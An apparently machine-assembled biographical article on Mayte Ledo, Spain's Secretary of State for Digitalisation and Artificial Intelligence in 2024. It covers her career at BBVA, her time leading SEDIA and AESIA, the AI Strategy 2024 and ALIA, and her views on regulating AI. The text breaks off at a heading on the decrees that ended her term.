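# Mayte Ledo: Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in 2024

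## From bank economist to Secretary of State: her career up to January 2024

Mayte Ledo (María Teresa Ledo Turiel) is a Spanish economist who was Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence from 9 January to 24 September 2024. She had previously worked in banking and in the private office of a minister, José Luis Escrivá, and has worked at the Bank of Spain since leaving the post. As Secretary of State she headed SEDIA, the government department in charge of digital and AI policy. The post also made her president of AESIA, the agency Spain created in 2023 to supervise AI systems.

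King Felipe VI appointed Ledo Secretary of State in *Real Decreto 40/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024) and ended her term in *Real Decreto 982/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024), both published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE). She held the post for about eight and a half months, all in 2024, and her official CV, the Banco de España's *Mayte Ledo*, lists it under that year alone. Accounts that date her term to 2023–2024 are wrong. The error may come from her joining the same ministry as chief of staff in November 2023.

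### Banking, 1994–2021

Ledo graduated in economics from the University of Valladolid in 1992 and completed a master's in economics and finance in 1994 at CEMFI, a graduate school of the Bank of Spain. She then took doctoral courses in economic analysis at the Complutense University of Madrid. Her CV lists these courses under 1996 but does not list a doctorate.

Her first employer was Argentaria, a Spanish banking group, where she analysed financial markets from 1994. In 1997 she moved to the research department of a rival, BBV, as a specialist in international economics and financial markets. Her speaker biography for the Mobile World Congress, the telecoms fair in Barcelona, correctly uses the name "BBV" for that year. The Banco de España CV uses "BBVA", but BBV and Argentaria merged to form BBVA only at the end of the decade. In 1999 she became the group's chief economist for economic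 and financial scenarios and kept that job for twelve years.

In 2010 Ledo took on responsibility for regulation in addition to her post as an economist. According to MWC Barcelona's biography, *Mayte Ledo*, she took charge of the bank's Financial Regulation Committee, which analysed how BBVA should respond to the new rules that followed the financial crisis. A year later she moved to the finance department, at first to follow regulatory trends and handle relations with regulators and supervisors. From 2014 she was also responsible for BBVA's recovery plan, which sets out how a large bank would restore its finances in a crisis. She therefore knew supervision from inside a supervised firm before she presided over a supervisory agency.

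The CV has a single entry for 2011 to 2019, "Dirección Financiera". The Congress biography also lists financial strategy from 2016 to 2018 and operations in 2018. Newsbook, a Spanish news site, reported in its coverage of her appointment that she was chief of staff to the bank's finance director between 2013 and 2016. None of this conflicts with the CV, and all the dates given in both the CV and the biography match.

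Two of the English texts need careful reading. The Congress biography gives her 2018 post as "Global Head of Operations of the financial group", which sounds as if she ran the whole bank, but according to Newsbook she led operational teams within the finance area. The English page of her first ministry, the Ministerio de Inclusión, Seguridad Social y Migraciones' *María Teresa Ledo Turiel*, is more misleading because it can be read to mean that she had been chief financial officer. She was chief of staff to the chief financial officer, as the Spanish wording shows.

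Her last job at BBVA, from 2019 to 2021, was global head of costs, purchasing and investment, the part of her banking career closest to technology. She oversaw what MWC Barcelona calls the Single Development Agenda, the bank's system for ranking and managing all its investments, most of which were in technology. She used data to decide which projects to fund, but did not build the systems herself, and neither her CV nor the biographies indicate any technical work on AI.

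### Chief of staff to José Luis Escrivá

Ledo entered government on 16 November 2021 as chief of staff to Escrivá, then Minister of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration. The next day's gazette index lists her appointment as Royal Decree 1008/2021 (BOE, 2021), and the government's record of the cabinet meeting also includes it (La Moncloa, *Consejo de Ministros*, 2021). She replaced Elena Biurrun, who moved to a directorate-general for humanitarian care in the same ministry.

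A chief of staff in this sense (*directora del Gabinete*) runs the office that directly assists a minister, and holds the rank of director-general. She is close to every decision, but the minister makes them, so it is hard to say what any one chief of staff achieved. MWC Barcelona credits Ledo with an active part in the ministry's "substantive reforms" but names none of them. The ministry handled pensions, social benefits and migration, which have little to do with digital policy.

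She stayed for two years. In November 2023 Escrivá became Minister of Digital Transformation and Ledo became his chief of staff. The BOE's *Real Decreto 887/2023, de 22 de noviembre* (2023) ended her previous appointment on 22 November, on the proposal of Escrivá's successor, Elma Saiz. The BOE's *Real Decreto 888/2023, de 22 de noviembre* (2023) appointed her to the new post from the same day.

Ledo had held no post in digital administration before 22 November 2023, although some accounts credit her with a career in it. She became Secretary of State seven weeks later, on 9 January 2024.

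### The post of Secretary of State and Artigas's departure

In Spain, a Secretary of State ranks directly below a minister, unlike in the United States, where the title belongs to the foreign minister. The minister proposes a candidate, the Council of Ministers deliberates, and the King makes the appointment by royal decree. Dismissal follows the same process, so a Secretary of State needs the minister's confidence to stay in office.

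SEDIA dates from January 2020. The trade news site esmartcity.es (2020) reported that it was created within what was then the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, alongside a separate Secretariat of State for telecommunications and digital infrastructure. The two remained separate under Ledo, so her brief did not include broadband and telecoms networks. Her ministry also had a third Secretary of State, for the civil service.

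The BOE's *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (2024), which organised the ministry seven weeks into her term, sets out SEDIA's work. Under the minister's direction, SEDIA promotes and regulates the digital economy, covers audiovisual services, and represents Spain on digital policy in the European Union and other international forums. In the consolidated text, nine of SEDIA's thirteen listed functions concern budgets, contracts, or grants and their follow-up. Ledo's years overseeing costs and investment at BBVA were relevant experience for this financial work.

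The consolidated text includes changes up to 29 November 2024, two months after Ledo left. It gives SEDIA three directorates-general: one for digital services and audiovisual communication, one for AI, and one for data. The first came out of a restructuring that the government approved that November (esmartcity.es, 2024), so it was not part of the department Ledo ran.

The Secretary of State chairs other bodies by virtue of the office, including Red.es, a public enterprise attached to the ministry through SEDIA. The Banco de España CV also lists the presidencies of AESIA and of INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, both for 2024.

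Ledo's only predecessor, Carme Artigas, had run SEDIA since its creation and had a very different background, as a technology entrepreneur. According to Euroamerica's *Carme Artigas* (2021), she co-founded the data company Synergic Partners in 2006, sold it to Telefónica at the end of 2015 and stayed on as chief executive until the end of 2018. According to her conference biography of December 2023, the Ministerio de Educación, Formación Profesional y Deportes' *Carme Artigas* (2023), the department was by then managing almost 30% of the Next Generation funds (the EU's post-pandemic recovery money) reaching Spain. The same text credits her with launching the national AI strategy and Kit Digital, a programme of digitalisation grants for small firms. Ledo would take over programmes that were already running and had large budgets.

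Artigas left on 27 December 2023. The BOE's *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023) ended her term on Escrivá's proposal. It includes the customary thanks but gives no reason for her departure, and no public explanation elsewhere settles why she left.

Two days later the government reorganised the ministry. The BOE's *Real Decreto 1236/2023, de 29 de diciembre* (2023) formally ended Escrivá's post as Minister of Digital Transformation, and he stayed on as head of an enlarged ministry that also covered the civil service. SEDIA had no Secretary of State for thirteen days.

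### The AI Act and Spain's early start on AESIA

The largest piece of regulation awaiting the new Secretary of State was European. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets duties to match:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring.
- **High risk:** systems used in areas such as hiring, credit or education may go on the market, but their providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, among others.
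- **Limited risk:** transparency duties apply. A chatbot's users, for instance, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** most other systems, spam filters included, carry no new obligations.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

When Ledo took office, the Act was not yet law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement in December 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the EU Council, but Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the text formally. The bans would apply six months after the Act entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most of the remainder after two years, or three for some high-risk products.

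The BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) created AESIA and approved its statute while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. According to the preamble, the draft regulation would oblige each member state to choose a national supervisory authority, and the government wanted one ready in advance. It had put the decree through an urgent procedure in June 2023. The budget law for 2022 had already authorised the government to promote an agency of this kind, and in December 2022 A Coruña had won the competition to host it.

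Because of its early start, AESIA existed before the law it was meant to enforce. Article 4 of its statute gives the agency the tasks of supervising, advising and training public bodies and private companies, along with powers to inspect and penalise. But the penalties depend on European law, and in January 2024 the AI Act did not yet provide any. Under the preamble, supervision was to be voluntary until the Act applied, with quality seals for responsible AI and regulated test environments where developers could try out high-risk systems. Article 10 adds a voluntary certification scheme for private firms. The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their existing powers over medical products, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over employment.

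Article 12 concerns Ledo most directly because it automatically makes the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence president of AESIA. The president represents the agency, signs its agreements, convenes and chairs the Governing Council, and breaks its ties. The president also proposes the agency's director, whom the Governing Council then appoints.

The agency's independence is open to question. Article 8 commits AESIA to autonomy and "technical independence", but the Secretary of State and four other ministry officials make up five of the nine voting members of its Governing Council. The other four are the director, one official each from the finance and industry ministries, and an outside expert in AI. The digital minister appoints every member except the president. A Secretary of State would therefore have had ample means to steer the agency, and would have answered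 to the minister.

The arrangements were partly in place by the end of 2023. On 13 December, esmartcity.es (2023) reported the names of the Governing Council's members, with Artigas as president. She left two weeks later, and the first director was chosen during Ledo's term.

### The decrees of 9 January 2024

Escrivá filled the vacancy with Ledo, his chief of staff. He proposed two decrees at the Council of Ministers on 9 January 2024, and the King signed both that day. The BOE's *Real Decreto 38/2024, de 9 de enero* (2024) ended her appointment as chief of staff, a post still under the ministry's old name, and Royal Decree 40/2024 made her Secretary of State. Both appeared in the gazette on 10 January.

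The ministry announced her appointment and three others in a press note, *Clara Mapelli y Mayte Ledo, nuevas secretarias de Estado* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). Clara Mapelli, a career civil servant with a doctorate in law, became Secretary of State for the civil service. Iria Álvarez, the new undersecretary, had followed Escrivá from the Ministry of Inclusion in November, as Ledo had. Agustina Piedrabuena, who replaced Ledo as chief of staff, was a telecommunications engineer who had advised earlier Secretariats of State for digital policy and telecoms, so she had a longer record in digital administration than Ledo. The note mentions Ledo's work as chief of staff, her studies and her responsibility for costs and investment at BBVA, but contains no statement from her and no programme for the post.

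## In office, January to September 2024

Few of the measures that the ministry announced during Ledo's term are attributed to her by name. Its list of press releases on her department, *Notes de premsa de la Secretaria d'Estat de Digitalització i Intel·ligència Artificial*, has 27 entries from 6 March to 3 September 2024. Escrivá, the minister, appears in three of the headlines and Ledo in none. The list also includes work by bodies outside SEDIA, such as an app from the Cadastre, the state property register, and an invoicing service from the digital administration office, which belonged to the ministry's civil service branch.

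Ledo acted personally on only a few documented occasions. Most importantly, she proposed the first director of AESIA in June.

### The minister's plans and the opposition's criticism, January 2024

Escrivá presented the ministry's programme to a committee of Congress on 29 January, twenty days after Ledo's appointment. The ministry's account of the hearing, *Escrivá propone tres grandes consensos* (2024), divides his AI plans into six strands: supercomputing, language data, talent, industrial applications, use in the public sector, and responsible and ethical AI.

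Mario Cortés, digital spokesman for the conservative Popular Party, the main opposition, argued that Spain had never had so much money for digitalisation or such poor results. He reminded Escrivá that SEDIA was already four years old (Congreso de los Diputados, 2024). More than 500 million euros for AI had paid for university chairs, councils and projects, but in his view the government had missed the goals that Artigas had presented to the committee. In a note the same day, the party put the government's promised spending on digital transformation at 20 billion euros and called it a lost historic opportunity (Partido Popular, *Mario Cortés*).

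Nearly all of this concerned the years before Ledo took office. On cybersecurity, Cortés blamed the "previous" Secretariat of State for quarrelling with the National Cryptologic Centre, which protects public-sector systems. In its note, the party left out the word "previous" and blamed arrogance and poor coordination at the Secretariat of State for a clash with the regional governments. Cortés also said that INCIBE, the cybersecurity institute, was failing to pay more than eighty suppliers.

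Escrivá replied that it was too early to judge the results. He said Germany was only now finishing its evaluation of labour reforms from 2003 to 2005, and Spain was still making the investments that Cortés wanted to assess. He invited Cortés to bring independent international comparisons. This is a fair point about a policy's effects, but the party had also asked how far each programme had got, which can be measured while the programme is still running. Escrivá had given one such figure in his opening speech, when he said the government had awarded about half of the 3 billion euros in Kit Digital, the grant scheme for small firms.

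Cortés also called AESIA undeveloped, and said that European law required an independent body but that the minister chose AESIA's director. Escrivá answered that the European regulation did not require an independent agency, although he had some sympathy for that model, having chaired Spain's independent fiscal authority for six years. In fact, AESIA's Governing Council chose the director, but the minister appointed almost all of the council's members. The final AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but lets each country decide what kind of body they should be.

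Escrivá did not dispute that the agency had yet to develop. He wanted it first to build analytical skills and hire specialists the civil service lacked, then to supervise once the rules were in place.

Escrivá also answered for the ministry in the Senate, where he appeared before the digital transformation committee on 7 March. According to the Partido Popular's *El PP exige a Escrivá un estricto control* (2024), its senators demanded strict control over how he distributed public money. No record has been found of Ledo appearing before a parliamentary committee as Secretary of State, though she may have done so. Her predecessor, Artigas, appeared before the Congress committee on 17 March 2021, at her own request, to report on the government's digitalisation plans (Congreso de los Diputados, 2021).

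### February to April: age verification and the IBM agreement

Ledo travelled to Kranj, Slovenia, for a UNESCO forum on the ethics of AI, which the ministry reported on 5 February in *La secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial participa* (2024). The Popular Party had pressed the issue of protecting children online in January, and on 12 March the government set up a working group to design an age-verification system for access to adult content. The ministry lists the working group among SEDIA's business, but Ledo's part in it is unknown.

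On 5 April, Minister Escrivá and Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared aims, after a meeting with the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. The ministry's *IBM y el Gobierno de España colaboran para impulsar la estrategia nacional* (2024) lists five participants in the meeting, and Ledo is not among them.

The memorandum has five principles:

- to promote foundation models, large and small, built for Spanish and the co-official languages (a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks);
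- to work together on a generative AI platform that uses open-source tools and runs on different kinds of hardware;
- to support national and regional AI strategies, for the benefit of the public sector and small firms;
- to encourage a community of developers who would build on the results;
- to use AI in the search for new materials for the semiconductor industry.

The ministry's announcement contains no budget for any of this. The first principle mattered most to SEDIA, because five weeks later the government made Spanish-language models a central part of its AI plan.

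### The AI Strategy 2024

The Council of Ministers approved the AI Strategy 2024 on 14 May, updating a 2020 national strategy written before large foundation models had changed the field. According to the ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), the government would fund it with 1,500 million euros in 2024 and 2025, on top of 600 million already mobilised. Most of the money came from Spain's Recovery Plan, which the EU finances, and from a later addition to that plan.

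The strategy has three axes, or broad aims, and eight "levers", or fields of action.

| Axis | Lever | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capacity to develop AI | 1. Supercomputing | 90 million euros for new AI clusters, to extend the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona; 20% of that machine's capacity for industry |
| | 2. Data storage | Rules and a quality seal for sustainable data centres |
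| | 3. Language models | ALIA |
| | 4. Talent | 160 million euros for grants, vocational training and teacher training, among other things |
| 2. Use of AI in the public and private sectors | 5. Public sector | A laboratory for pilot projects, GobTech Lab, and common rules for government data |
| | 6. Private sector | 300 million euros for advice to small firms, 350 million for an extension of Kit Digital to AI products, 400 million to finance AI companies |
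| | 7. Cybersecurity | A cybersecurity law and support for security firms that use AI |
| 3. Transparent, responsible and human-centred AI | 8. AESIA | The agency's work as think tank, supervisor and international representative |

The three measures for private firms total 1,050 million euros, far more than any other lever received. The ministry gave no figure for AESIA in its announcement.

Escrivá presented the strategy to the press and signed the prologue to the full text, the ministry's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024). The strategy closely follows his January speech. All eight levers have a counterpart there, including the data centres and the cybersecurity law, which he had listed separately from his plans for AI. Ledo had been his chief of staff until three weeks before that speech and may well have helped to prepare it, but neither the announcement of the strategy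 nor its prologue mentions her.

Her department's formal task was to coordinate the strategy, in which every ministry would take part. A new interministerial commission, chaired by the Secretary of State, was to monitor its progress. Ledo was therefore responsible for carrying out the two-year plan, but she left office less than halfway through it.

### ALIA

ALIA is a family of publicly funded language models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages. Escrivá described it in the strategy's prologue as one of the main novelties. In January he had told Congress that existing models draw mostly on material from the internet, which often has an English-speaking slant, and that a model trained on more Spanish sources should reproduce fewer of those biases. The government promised that Spanish and the co-official languages would make up more than 20% of ALIA's training material. The ministry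 put their share in existing models at under 5%.

Collecting text was only the first of the plan's four stages, and a larger share of Spanish text does not by itself make a better model. Research centres would first assemble large bodies of text, with secure and controlled access, then train the foundation models, derive specialised versions from them, and set up a way of testing the results. Companies and public bodies could build their own applications on these models.

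Some of this work had begun before Ledo took office. Escrivá told Congress in January that the state had spent roughly 20 million euros on text and data in Spanish and 7.5 million on the other languages. He expected the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, home of MareNostrum 5, to coordinate much of the work. Fifteen specialist institutions, including the Basque language technology centre HiTZ and a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, joined a governance agreement. They first met on 13 May, the day before the strategy was approved, and the government expected the first results by the end of the summer.

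In the prologue Escrivá also promised that AESIA would supervise and certify the ALIA models. Ledo headed the department that coordinated the plan behind ALIA and presided over the agency that was to certify it. The statute allowed her to hold both roles, but the overlap gave grounds for the doubts about independence that Cortés had raised in January.

### AESIA gets a director and a home

When Ledo became its president, AESIA had a statute and a Governing Council but no director. The ministry opened the selection for the post on 8 April and closed it on 9 May, having received 106 applications from business, universities and other fields.

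A committee of experts then advised Ledo, who as president of the agency still chose whom to propose. According to the ministry's *El Consejo Rector de la AESIA nombra a Ignasi Belda* (2024), the experts assessed some of the candidates on their academic and technical experience in AI, their management and leadership, their legal knowledge and ethical perspective, and their contacts in business, institutions and universities. The ministry did not name the experts in its announcement or explain who had selected the candidates they assessed.

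She proposed Ignasi Belda, and the Governing Council appointed him on 12 June, just under five weeks after applications closed. Belda is a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and technology law, both useful for an agency that would have to apply a law about AI. He had run the Barcelona Science Park, a public institution for research and innovation, and in 2019 he founded MiWEndo Solutions, which developed a device to help detect malignant polyps in the colon. The appointment put a specialist in charge of the agency's daily work, under a president whose background was in economics and finance.

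As Secretary of State, Ledo also signed the official notice of the appointment, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), which was published on 14 June and gave Belda's legal name, Ignacio Belda Reig. Her signature only made the appointment public, as her influence on it had come earlier, through the proposal.

The minister, Escrivá, was more visibly involved than Ledo in arranging AESIA's headquarters. On 8 May he met Inés Rey, the mayor of A Coruña, to settle the last details of the agency's launch. On 18 June the ministry and the city council agreed that the city would hand over La Terraza, a building in the centre, for AESIA's use. The agency's presentation followed on 19 June, and the ministry headlined its note with Escrivá's description of AESIA as a pioneer in Europe. The headlines about the two June events mention no role for Ledo.

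The strategy had given the new director a broad brief. Besides supervising high-risk systems, AESIA was to become a "Think & Do Tank" that would hold forums on subjects such as work, education, medicine and copyright, publish their conclusions and lead a national debate on which decisions people should leave to machines. It was also to follow "frontier" AI, meaning systems that might be extremely powerful or socially harmful, and to work with the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States. The strategy lists several institutions as models, including Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed a month before the government approved the strategy.

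Little of this could start immediately, because Belda first had to recruit the rest of the staff and the AI Act entered into force only on 1 August. The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, more than four months after Ledo left.

### Advisory council, interministerial commission and other chairs

On 21 June, two days after AESIA's presentation, the government set up an International AI Advisory Council. Like the age-verification group, this was an initiative in SEDIA's field in which Ledo's personal role is unclear.

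Ledo chaired the first meeting of the interministerial commission on 23 July, ten weeks after the approval of the strategy it was to follow. The ministry's *Primera reunión de la Comisión Interministerial de Conectividad y Digitalización* (2024) lists the commission's members as the officials in charge of technology and digital transformation in each ministry. They discussed possible uses of AI in the public sector, digital training for civil servants, the management of government data and a work plan for later sessions. Belda attended, as did Manuel González Bedia, the director general responsible for planning in advanced digital technologies and the language economy. The ministry announced no decisions from the meeting, and Ledo left office two months later.

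Her post also made her chair of Red.es and INCIBE. INCIBE had mobilised about 12 million euros for work that combined AI and cybersecurity, and had set aside another 48 million to buy innovative products in the same field.

Much of SEDIA's remaining work in these months was grants and training. In April it opened a call for shared data spaces in particular industries, and in June the government invited proposals for AI research projects. In July the ministry presented a 120-million-euro AI training programme with the science ministry. The last entry on the list from Ledo's term, dated 3 September, three weeks before she left office, is an announcement of 200 million euros to train professionals in digitalisation and AI.

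## What she said about AI, its risks and its regulation

Only two public texts set out Ledo's views on AI at any length. One is an interview from mid-2024, when she was Secretary of State, published in COIT's *Desafíos y soluciones para la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), issue 232 of *BIT*, the magazine of Spain's professional association of telecommunications engineers. The other is a one-page article from September 2025, a year after she left office. Her speeches are available only as summaries by the ministry or the organisers, one of them a single sentence long.

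### Speeches and meetings, February to May 2024

At the UNESCO forum in Kranj in February, Ledo took part in the opening ceremony and spoke at a ministerial session on regional approaches to the ethical governance of AI. There is no transcript of her speech, and the only account is a press note from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, so the emphasis may be the ministry's.

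According to the note, she highlighted Spain's pioneering role in the EU's approval of the world's first AI regulation. She praised the law as adaptable, meant to evolve with the technology. She also spoke of the public sector's leadership in responsible innovation, so that AI would benefit all citizens.

Her claims about the law need qualifying. The AI Act was still awaiting adoption, and China already had rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, as García Mexía (2025) points out in *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación*. The EU's law was the first to cover AI across the whole economy. It is only partly adaptable. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within areas the Act already names. García Mexía quotes the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the risk categories as predefined and closed.

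Ledo closed the engineers' congress in Alicante, held on 17 and 18 April. COIT summarises her speech in one sentence, reporting that she stressed the good use of AI, and cybersecurity as a key tool of control. It is unclear what she thought cybersecurity should control. According to the magazine's editorial, regulation versus innovation was a constant theme of the congress. The magazine's interviewer later asked Ledo about it.

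At the end of May she travelled to the United States with the minister, Escrivá, where they met the management of Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon and discussed topics including responsible AI, data centres and semiconductors. But *Escrivá aboga por una IA transparente y abierta* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024) quotes only the minister's views, including his call for minimum global standards on AI. Her name also appears on a speaker page of MWC Barcelona and on a page for the 2024 ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but neither page contains any remarks by her.

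### Regulation and leadership in the *BIT* interview

The interview has ten questions. It dates from between mid-May and the end of July 2024, since Ledo refers to the AI Strategy published in May and expects the AI Act to enter into force within weeks. Some of her answers are bulleted lists of programmes, which suggests that she or her staff wrote them. Much of the text describes public funding, such as the €4 billion in the Next Tech investment fund and €224 million for buying innovative cybersecurity products.

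The interviewer accepted that Europe needed regulation to protect rights and freedoms, but asked whether it was forgetting to lead in the technology itself, when a lead would give it more weight in the world and strengthen its commitment to social values and ethics.

Ledo replied that regulation need not come at the expense of leadership. In her account, the AI Act tries to protect rights without obstructing innovation, and its clear limits give companies the legal certainty to innovate without fear of unknowingly breaking a rule. She said that trust and legal certainty were crucial for both consumers and businesses. In an earlier answer about AESIA, she had said that confidence in AI models makes it easier for industries to adopt them.

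Ledo was arguing for responsible innovation and wider use of AI, but the interviewer had asked who would develop the technology. A country can adopt AI quickly and safely while buying all of it abroad. On development, she relied on public policy: research infrastructure, cooperation between government and companies, and ALIA. In a later answer, she said Spain should create technology and not only consume it. She gave no figures and no example of regulation helping a country lead.

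### The case against the European model

García Mexía made the interviewer's objection more forcefully a year later. He is a parliamentary lawyer who also heads digital law at the firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. He asked how Europe could give AI its own stamp of respect for human dignity if it had no influence over the technology's design. His figures include the following:

- In 2023 the United States produced 61 notable AI models, the EU 21 and China 15.
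- Of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) created in the EU between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved abroad, 32 of them to the United States.
- The EU has more than 100 digital laws and more than 270 regulators.
- Some 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized firms call it their biggest.

This evidence does not refute Ledo, because the figures for models and unicorns cover years before the AI Act applied and the survey results concern regulation in general. The EU also produced more notable models than China. Europe was behind the United States and had many rules, but the figures do not show that the rules were the cause. García Mexía himself says more investment in digital innovation is the key, which is close to the second half of Ledo's answer.

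He has a better case on legal certainty. He cites Ebers's complaints that the Act defines AI too broadly, could penalise a company twice for the same conduct and creates overlapping enforcement bodies. In Spain, for example, the government's draft bill of March 2025 would have AESIA share supervision with the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the judiciary's governing council, depending on the field. A company that didn't know which of them supervised it would lack the legal certainty Ledo described.

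Compliance also costs money, even when the rules are clear. García Mexía reports a Commission estimate of at least 100,000 euros for a firm with more than 50 employees. Much of the detail was still missing when Ledo gave the interview. La Moncloa's June 2024 slides, *AESIA*, show that the ministry expected general work on applying the Act to last until 2026 and sector-specific work until 2027.

Ledo claimed only that clear limits can encourage innovation, and García Mexía's evidence does not refute that. It gives more reason to doubt that the AI Act, as Spain planned to enforce it, would set clear limits.

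The two are closer than the titles of the debate suggest. García Mexía calls public intervention indispensable, but he objects to one broad law for the whole economy and prefers rules for particular sectors, as in Switzerland and California. His Californian example is the governor's September 2024 veto of a bill on advanced AI systems, but the same governor signed a law on the most advanced models a year later. In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, a talk at a summer school in Zaragoza, Casanovas (2025) shared Ledo's starting point and called the choice between regulation and innovation false.

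### The roles she gave AESIA

*BIT* asked Ledo how AESIA contributes to an understanding of AI's positive effect on productivity. She answered with four roles for the agency:

- to supervise compliance with European AI law, so that people share the benefits fairly and the risks stay low;
- to validate AI models, such as ALIA, and make sure that they are reliable and safe before they reach the market;
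- to act as a think tank and lead a national debate on the limits of AI;
- to encourage research and development in AI.

She mentioned productivity again only when she discussed the last role and called research essential to it. The ministry's June slides also describe AESIA as promoting innovation, mainly through a test environment for AI systems and by developing good practices.

Her claim about validation is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. ALIA's foundation models are general-purpose models, and the Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to supervise compliance with the rules for such models. No national agency has to approve them before release. García Mexía notes that Spain's draft bill excludes general-purpose models because it is up to the EU to regulate them.

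National authorities mostly deal with AI systems, the complete products built around a model. In García Mexía's example, ChatGPT is a system and GPT is the model inside it. Market surveillance authorities such as AESIA check systems after they have gone on sale. If a high-risk system needs an outside assessment before then, an independent accredited body carries it out.

The ministry was more careful in the slides, which do not name Ledo. It wrote that AESIA would evaluate models such as Spain's ALIA family in coordination with the European AI Office, which would enforce the transparency duties for general-purpose models. The ministry listed an evaluation of ALIA among AESIA's next steps, to produce good practices.

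The government was free to ask AESIA, its own agency, to test government models, and AESIA's statute provided for voluntary certification. If Ledo meant only that, she was right about ALIA. But she spoke of AI models in general and named ALIA as an example, so a reader of *BIT* could easily have concluded that AESIA would have to approve other developers' models before release, a power the Act does not give it.

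### How she described the risks

When Ledo discussed AI's risks in the interview, she mostly named principles that should guard against them: fairness, transparency, privacy, ethics, responsibility and *seguridad*, which can mean safety or security. She gave no example of an AI system harming anyone and did not say which dangers worried her most.

Asked how to explain the benefits, limits and risks of AI to companies and society, she listed awareness campaigns, workshops and public debates. She said the government was promoting work with the private sector on "coherent and effective messages" about AI, backed by scientific evidence. *BIT* made this its headline. Companies that sell AI have an interest in how the public sees its risks, and Ledo did not explain how the government would keep joint messages impartial.

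She spoke most about cybersecurity. She acknowledged that AI brought new challenges and listed what the cybersecurity institute INCIBE was doing about them. Its work included training camps, a telephone helpline (017) for people who think they face an online threat, tools to protect users of AI, and support for start-ups. She also said that Spain ranked fourth in the world and third in Europe in the Global Cybersecurity Index. That index measures cybersecurity in general, so it is weak evidence of how well Spain could handle attacks that use AI.

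### AI in finance, September 2025

By September 2025 Ledo was a director general at the Bank of Spain. In *How AI is reshaping finance*, an article for the magazine of the financial policy forum Eurofi, Ledo (2025) was more specific about risk than she had been in office. She wrote that a financial shock may spread further if many institutions rely on similar algorithms or misuse them. She was also concerned that financial institutions increasingly depend on one another and that a few providers control AI infrastructure.

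She discussed the use of AI to score people who apply for credit, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, and called transparency essential to prevent discrimination in lending. The Bank of Spain, her new employer, was to be the market surveillance authority for these systems, so it would enforce part of the law she had defended in 2024.

Most of the article is about opportunities. Ledo expected AI to give central banks better readings of inflation, employment and growth, because economies often behave in non-linear ways that traditional forecasting models handle badly. She wanted more computing power, more open data with confidentiality safeguards, and projects attractive enough to keep scarce specialists. The bank would open an innovation hub to help the financial sector use AI in line with the Act's transparency requirements. As in the *BIT* interview, she treated regulating AI and adopting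 it as compatible.

Banco de España (2025) also announced her as a speaker on a panel at Eurofi's forum in Copenhagen on 17 September. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services?* (2025) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers, but one was an official from a eurozone central bank. Ledo is the only speaker in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services in the short to medium term?* who fits that description, so the official's remarks are very probably hers. The official said that about a third of the bank's staff already used pre-programmed AI agents, and that the bank was monitoring how useful the agents were for different tasks.

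Another passage may also be hers, since it covers the same topics as her article. In it, an official warned that supervisors find it harder to justify their decisions as their AI models become more complex, so humans must keep oversight. Supervisors would need to build their own models and understand the banks' models well enough to detect bias in lending.

Ledo did not mention humans losing control of AI, or catastrophic risk, in the *BIT* interview or the 2025 article on finance, and neither subject appears in the summaries of her speeches in office. She also did not discuss the AI Act's special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. None of *BIT*'s ten questions raised these subjects, and the article was about finance, so her silence does not show what she thought about them.

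## Her replacement, her move to the Bank of Spain and what followed

José Luis Escrivá left the ministry in early September 2024 to become governor of the Bank of Spain, and Ledo joined him there less than three weeks later. María González Veracruz, a Socialist politician who already held another senior post in the ministry, took over SEDIA.

### Escrivá's departure

The business newspaper El Cronista reported that the government and the Popular Party had negotiated for more than two months over the leadership of the Bank of Spain and failed to agree. On 4 September the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, presented Escrivá as the government's candidate to a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, as the law requires before a governor is appointed.

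The Partido Popular (2024) objected that Escrivá would be judging policies he had helped to make as a minister, such as his pension reform. Spain's fiscal authority had found that the reform added to the deficit, and the party doubted that the Bank of Spain would report this with Escrivá in charge.

The King appointed Escrivá the next day, on the prime minister's proposal (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 891/2024, de 5 de septiembre*, 2024). Óscar López, until then head of the prime minister's private office, became digital minister (Ayllon, *Óscar López, new Minister of Digital Transformation and the Civil Service*, 2024). Both men were sworn in on 6 September. The government had hurried the ceremony so that Escrivá could attend the European Central Bank's meeting on 12 September.

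Ledo therefore spent her last eighteen days as Secretary of State under López, a minister who had not chosen her.

### The decrees of 24 September 2024

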